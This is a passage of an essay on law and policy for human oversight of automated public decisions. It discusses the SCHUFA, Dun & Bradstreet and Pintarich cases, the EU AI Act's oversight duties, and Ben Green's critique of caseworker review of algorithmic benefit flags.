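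A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave the lender a negative report about her. SCHUFA told her what her score was and roughly how it calculated scores, but it kept the factors and their weights secret and said that its customers made the actual decisions. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally prohibits decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone, unless a law authorises them, a contract requires them or the person consents. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled that calculating a score is itself such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The German court had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan.

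The CJEU was worried about a gap in protection. If the bank alone were treated as making the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank generally couldn't explain it because it didn't have the information. The ruling deals with this problem of divided knowledge by placing the duty to explain on the company that has the information.

Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the judges relied on the German court's description of how banks behave. In a benefits agency, somebody would have to find out how caseworkers use the flags. If they confirm nearly all flags without reading the files, the flag is probably the decision, and the agency needs a law that authorises it and protects claimants. If they confirm most flags after checking the files, they may be reaching the same conclusions on their own. The confirmation rate alone can't distinguish the two. A ruling that the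 flag was the decision would not clear a caseworker of blame, since she could still have opened the file.

The Australian case *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) raised the opposite problem, because an official sent what looked like a decision without having made one. Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office about A$1.16 million, including about A$335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to waive the interest. An official, Ian Celantano, discussed payment with both men and then typed some details into a template, from which the computer produced a letter agreeing to accept A$839,115.43, a sum "inclusive of" estimated interest. Relying on the letter, Pintarich borrowed money and paid on time. The office later told him the letter was a mistake and that he still owed most of the interest.

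Celantano testified that he hadn't read the letter before it went out. He had made no decision about the interest because he mistakenly thought he lacked the authority to waive so much. Two of the three Federal Court of Australia judges who heard the case held that a decision requires "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" and an outward expression of it. Celantano had reached a conclusion about when Pintarich should pay, but none about the interest, so the office had not waived it.

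Justice Kerr dissented. He thought the case was no different from one in which an official dictates a letter, gets it back with an error and signs it unread. He also warned that automation was making the majority's idea of a decision out of date, and he doubted their view that such unfairness would seldom arise. The High Court refused to hear a further appeal (Campbell, 2018, *Automated ATO ‘decision’ letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails*). *Deliberation and automation*, an academic article on the case, argues for a more flexible and modern reading of "decision".

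Celantano did not know he was making the promise that mattered to Pintarich. That may excuse him from blame for making a false promise, but not for failing to read the letter. Whether the office should keep its word is a separate question. The majority's test lets an agency benefit from its official's inattention, while the person who relied on the letter bears the loss.

It is unclear how the test would apply to a caseworker who confirms her 200th flag without reading it. She means to confirm it, but she may not have reached a conclusion about whether the claimant owes money. Parliament can avoid the problem by passing a law that treats a computer's output as the agency's decision, as Australia has done for registering business names.

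### What is in force

The EU's AI Act contains the most detailed rules on what people who oversee a system must be able to know, but most of them don't apply yet. They cover "high-risk" systems, which include those that public authorities use to decide who gets benefits or has to repay them. The rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but in July *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for benefits systems and most other public uses, because technical standards and national supervisors were not ready. The rules won't apply to a system already in use by then until its design changes significantly, but public authorities must bring all their high-risk systems into compliance by 2 August 2030.

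The duty to promote "AI literacy" has applied since February 2025, but the same regulation weakened it. Organisations previously had to do their best to ensure that staff had sufficient knowledge. Now they must take measures "to support the development of" that knowledge, and need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The European Union justified the change mainly by the burden on companies, especially small ones. That is a weak reason to relax the duty for a national benefits agency, which is covered by the same rule as a small shop that uses a chatbot.

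Elsewhere, the main rules already apply. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, sets a test of whether a decision had "meaningful human involvement". Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has bound most federal departments since 2020. The White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21 required US federal agencies to adopt minimum practices for "high-impact" AI by April 2026, though an agency's chief AI officer can waive some of them.

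These rules don't cover the same systems. The AI Act applies to systems that infer from their inputs how to produce an output, and the preamble to the original Act excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people. The Act therefore probably wouldn't have covered Robodebt's income averaging. The Canadian directive covers any technology that assists or replaces an official's judgment. This makes more sense if the aim is to protect people from false debts, because a false debt is no less harmful when the formula behind it is simple.

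### What people must be able to know

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's edition of the amended Act, sets out how it divides the work. The provider, usually the company that built the system, must supply instructions that state its accuracy and how that was measured and, when appropriate, how it performs for particular groups. Under Article 14, the provider must also design the system so that the people overseeing it can:

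- understand its capacities and limitations, and notice when it behaves oddly
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard or override the output in any particular case
- stop the system

Under Article 26, the agency must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, and suspend its use if there is reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Under Article 27, a public body must assess the system's impact on fundamental rights before first using it. The assessment must describe who is likely to be affected, how the system could harm them, how people will oversee it and what the agency will do if harm occurs.

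Most of these duties fall on organisations. Article 14 requires a provider to enable a caseworker to understand the system, a duty it can meet even if she never does. If she confirms a false flag, the Act does not settle whether she knew enough to be to blame. A caseworker whose agency gave her no training or no authority to override the system could still cite Article 26 as evidence that the fault lay with those above her. One who had both would find it harder to plead ignorance.

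In deciding whether human involvement was meaningful, the British Act requires people to consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. If nobody was meaningfully involved, the claimant is entitled to information about the decision, a chance to respond and a review by a person. The claimant therefore gets extra protection when the caseworker lacked awareness, but this doesn't imply that the caseworker did wrong. Canadian departments must complete a questionnaire that assigns each system one of four impact levels, and at the two highest a person must make the final decision. Under the American memorandum, a system can count as high-impact even when a person oversees it, so an agency can't escape the rules by adding a caseworker who confirms everything.

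The table sorts the main duties by the kind of awareness they support.

| Kind of awareness | EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Rules already in force elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| What one is doing | Instructions and design that let staff interpret the output | Canada: training in how the system works. UK: meaningful involvement, or safeguards for the claimant |
| Effects | Accuracy figures; monitoring; an assessment of who could be harmed | Canada and US: impact assessment, testing and monitoring |
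| Moral significance | The assessment must identify risks to fundamental rights | Canada: testing for unintended bias. US: a named person accepts the risk |
| Alternatives | Staff can override or stop the system and have authority to do so | Canada: a person decides at the higher impact levels. US: human oversight and intervention |

The row on effects leaves out a figure the benefits agency needs, which is how common overpayments are among its claims. The provider's accuracy figures can't include this rate, and without it nobody can work out that three flags in four are wrong. The agency's duty to monitor the system might eventually reveal the problem, but only after the notices had gone out. If the impact assessment also required the agency to estimate what share of flags will be right, the agency would have to combine the overpayment rate with the accuracy figures before sending any notices.

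These laws do least to ensure awareness of moral significance. An agency can record that people with irregular jobs will get more false flags without ever asking whether that is acceptable. The AI Act does not expressly require anybody to weigh false flags against missed overpayments when choosing a threshold, or to tell the caseworker about that choice. It directs the EU's AI Office to produce a questionnaire, possibly as an automated tool, to simplify the impact assessment. The questionnaire could prompt officials to think about harms they would have missed, or they could complete it without much thought. The American signature requirement is more promising because it identifies an authorising official who can't later deny having seen the risk, although her signature doesn't show that she had good reasons for accepting it.

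There may be a sound reason for this gap. A law can more easily require a department to measure how often a system flags cases wrongly than require an official to care about those errors. And if a government prescribed the right moral view of every trade-off, it would be making the judgments it wanted officials to make. It could still require officials to write down the trade-off and defend it.

More awareness isn't always better. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) deliberately doesn't tell employees that its model referred a case, so that they will judge the request on its merits. An employee who doesn't know a system was involved has no recommendation to defer to, but she can hardly remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, as Article 14 of the EU's AI Act envisages. The Act doesn't bind Britain, but a European agency that copied DWP would have to decide who, if not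 the caseworker, was overseeing the system.

### What the claimant must be told

People in the EU can also ask for an explanation of an automated decision. In the leading case, C-203/22, an Austrian mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor credit risk. According to the judgment, the information Dun & Bradstreet gave her suggested that her credit standing was very good. The Austrian court saw clear signs that this information was false.

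The court's expert thought the woman who was scored should get her own data, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted her to see a list of scores that the same rule had produced over about a year, so that she could check the explanation. The CJEU required less. The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data (quoted in datenschutz notizen, *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*), but it need not disclose the algorithm (Data Protection Hub, *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*). The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how far different data would have changed the result. The explanation has to let her understand and challenge the decision (CJEU press release, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). A company that thinks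 this would reveal a trade secret must take the matter to an authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides (MLex, *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says*, 2025).

The duty to explain a decision falls on the organisation, so a benefits agency could satisfy it even if its caseworkers don't know the explanation. A specialist in another office might write it months after the debt notice. But the caseworker needed much of the same information before she confirmed the flag. If the explanation is "We would not have flagged you if we had recorded the £900 as a single payment", the claimant knows to dispute how the payment was recorded, and the caseworker would have known to check it. An agency that can give the claimant this explanation can usually show it to the caseworker before she decides.

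The caseworker and the claimant don't need exactly the same information. The caseworker also needs to know how often such flags are wrong, though that error rate does little to explain why the system flagged this claimant. The claimant may need to know which office holds the wrong record, whereas the caseworker may only need to know that it is wrong.

Under the GDPR, the right to an explanation applies only to decisions that rest solely on automated processing, so a claimant may get a better explanation when no official considered her case than when one did. The SCHUFA ruling narrows this gap for scores that officials follow almost automatically. Article 86 of the AI Act would narrow it further by giving people a right to learn what part a high-risk system played in a decision, even if an official made it. The 2026 regulation didn't postpone Article 86, but it postponed the article that defines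 high-risk systems, so the new right probably has little effect before December 2027.

### Green's objection to oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 policies that call for such oversight. He argues that people can't reliably do what the policies ask of them, as experiments on how people follow advice suggest. He also argues that the policies help governments justify using systems that are too flawed to use at all, because the policies make it look as though somebody is guarding against mistakes.

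The second fault follows from the first only if the safeguard changes what agencies are willing to do and what the public will accept, as Green claims it does. A useless safeguard does no harm if the agency would have bought the system anyway. But a minister who could not defend sending debt notices based on flags that are wrong three times in four might defend it by adding that "a trained official reviews every case". Green's claim seems plausible, but it would be hard to measure how often such assurances have had this effect.

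Green also worries about who takes the blame, drawing on the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish compares the person nearest an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology and its makers by letting the blame fall on a person who had little control. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. An indicator light led operators to believe a valve was shut, but the light showed only whether the signal to shut it had been sent. The operators misjudged the state of the reactor, but it is hard to see how they should have known better.

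A caseworker who gets 200 flags a day and has a button marked "reject" is in a similar position. Article 14's warning about automation bias could make her position worse if an agency treats the warning as proof that she knew the danger. Investigators in Robodebt used the phrase "ought to have known" about a senior official, and it would be much harsher if applied to her.

Blame doesn't always fall on the person nearest the decision. The Dutch cabinet resigned over the childcare benefits scandal, and the officials whom the Robodebt inquiries criticised most were senior managers. But those cases drew years of public attention. When a single false debt comes to light, a manager may find it simpler to correct the caseworker than to question the system. Elish's idea describes blame that lands on the wrong person, so it doesn't excuse a caseworker who had time to read the file and didn't bother.

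One reply to Green is that newer rules require more than a person's presence. The AI Act requires providers to build systems that people can oversee, and requires agencies to give those people training, authority and support. Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) argue that oversight can work if the overseer has enough power over the system, access to the relevant facts, self-control and the right intentions. Green could answer that these are good conditions, but that requiring them doesn't create them. For example, a tired caseworker who has been warned about automation bias still has only 2.4 minutes for a file.

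Caseworkers can be useful even if they are poor at catching errors. If a claimant's employer went bankrupt and can't supply payslips, she can tell a caseworker, who can ask for other evidence. This is a good reason to employ caseworkers, but their presence isn't evidence that the flags are safe. Oversight is sometimes effective. Staff in Allegheny County followed the risk score less often when a fault had made it wrong. Green thinks agencies should have to establish how well oversight works in a particular office before they start using a system there.

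### Showing that oversight works

Under Green's proposal, an agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for a decision. If it relied on people to oversee the system, it would need evidence that they could do so. The public could then review the case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. Article 27 of the AI Act requires less. The agency must describe its oversight measures but need not show that they work, and it sends the results to a supervisory authority instead of consulting the public.

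A benefits agency could test its caseworkers by mixing 200 flags that it knows to be false into their ordinary work. Suppose they reject 60% of these, and also wrongly reject 10% of correct flags. At those rates, they would stop 294 of the 490 false demands in the earlier example of 650 flags. The other 196 would still go out, along with 144 correct ones, so most of the people who got a demand would owe nothing. For 90% of the demands to be right, the caseworkers would have to reject about 97% of the false flags. An agency that learned this beforehand would do better to raise the threshold or improve the system than to give the caseworkers more training.

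The test has to resemble the real job. Caseworkers who know they are being tested, or who handle 20 files instead of 200, will probably catch more mistakes. The agency would also need to repeat the test, since a new version of the software may make different mistakes and the workload may grow.

A critic could say that Green holds automated systems to a standard that human decisions never had to meet. Nobody required agencies to prove that their old paper reviews worked, and blocking a system for lack of evidence can leave claimants with a worse one. Amsterdam may have done this when it abandoned its welfare model. The fairest comparison is therefore between caseworkers with the system, caseworkers without it and, where the law allows, the system alone. If caseworkers without the system send fewer false demands and find nearly as many overpayments, the agency has little reason to buy it. If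 the system alone does as well as the system with caseworkers, the agency shouldn't tell claimants that caseworker review protects them.
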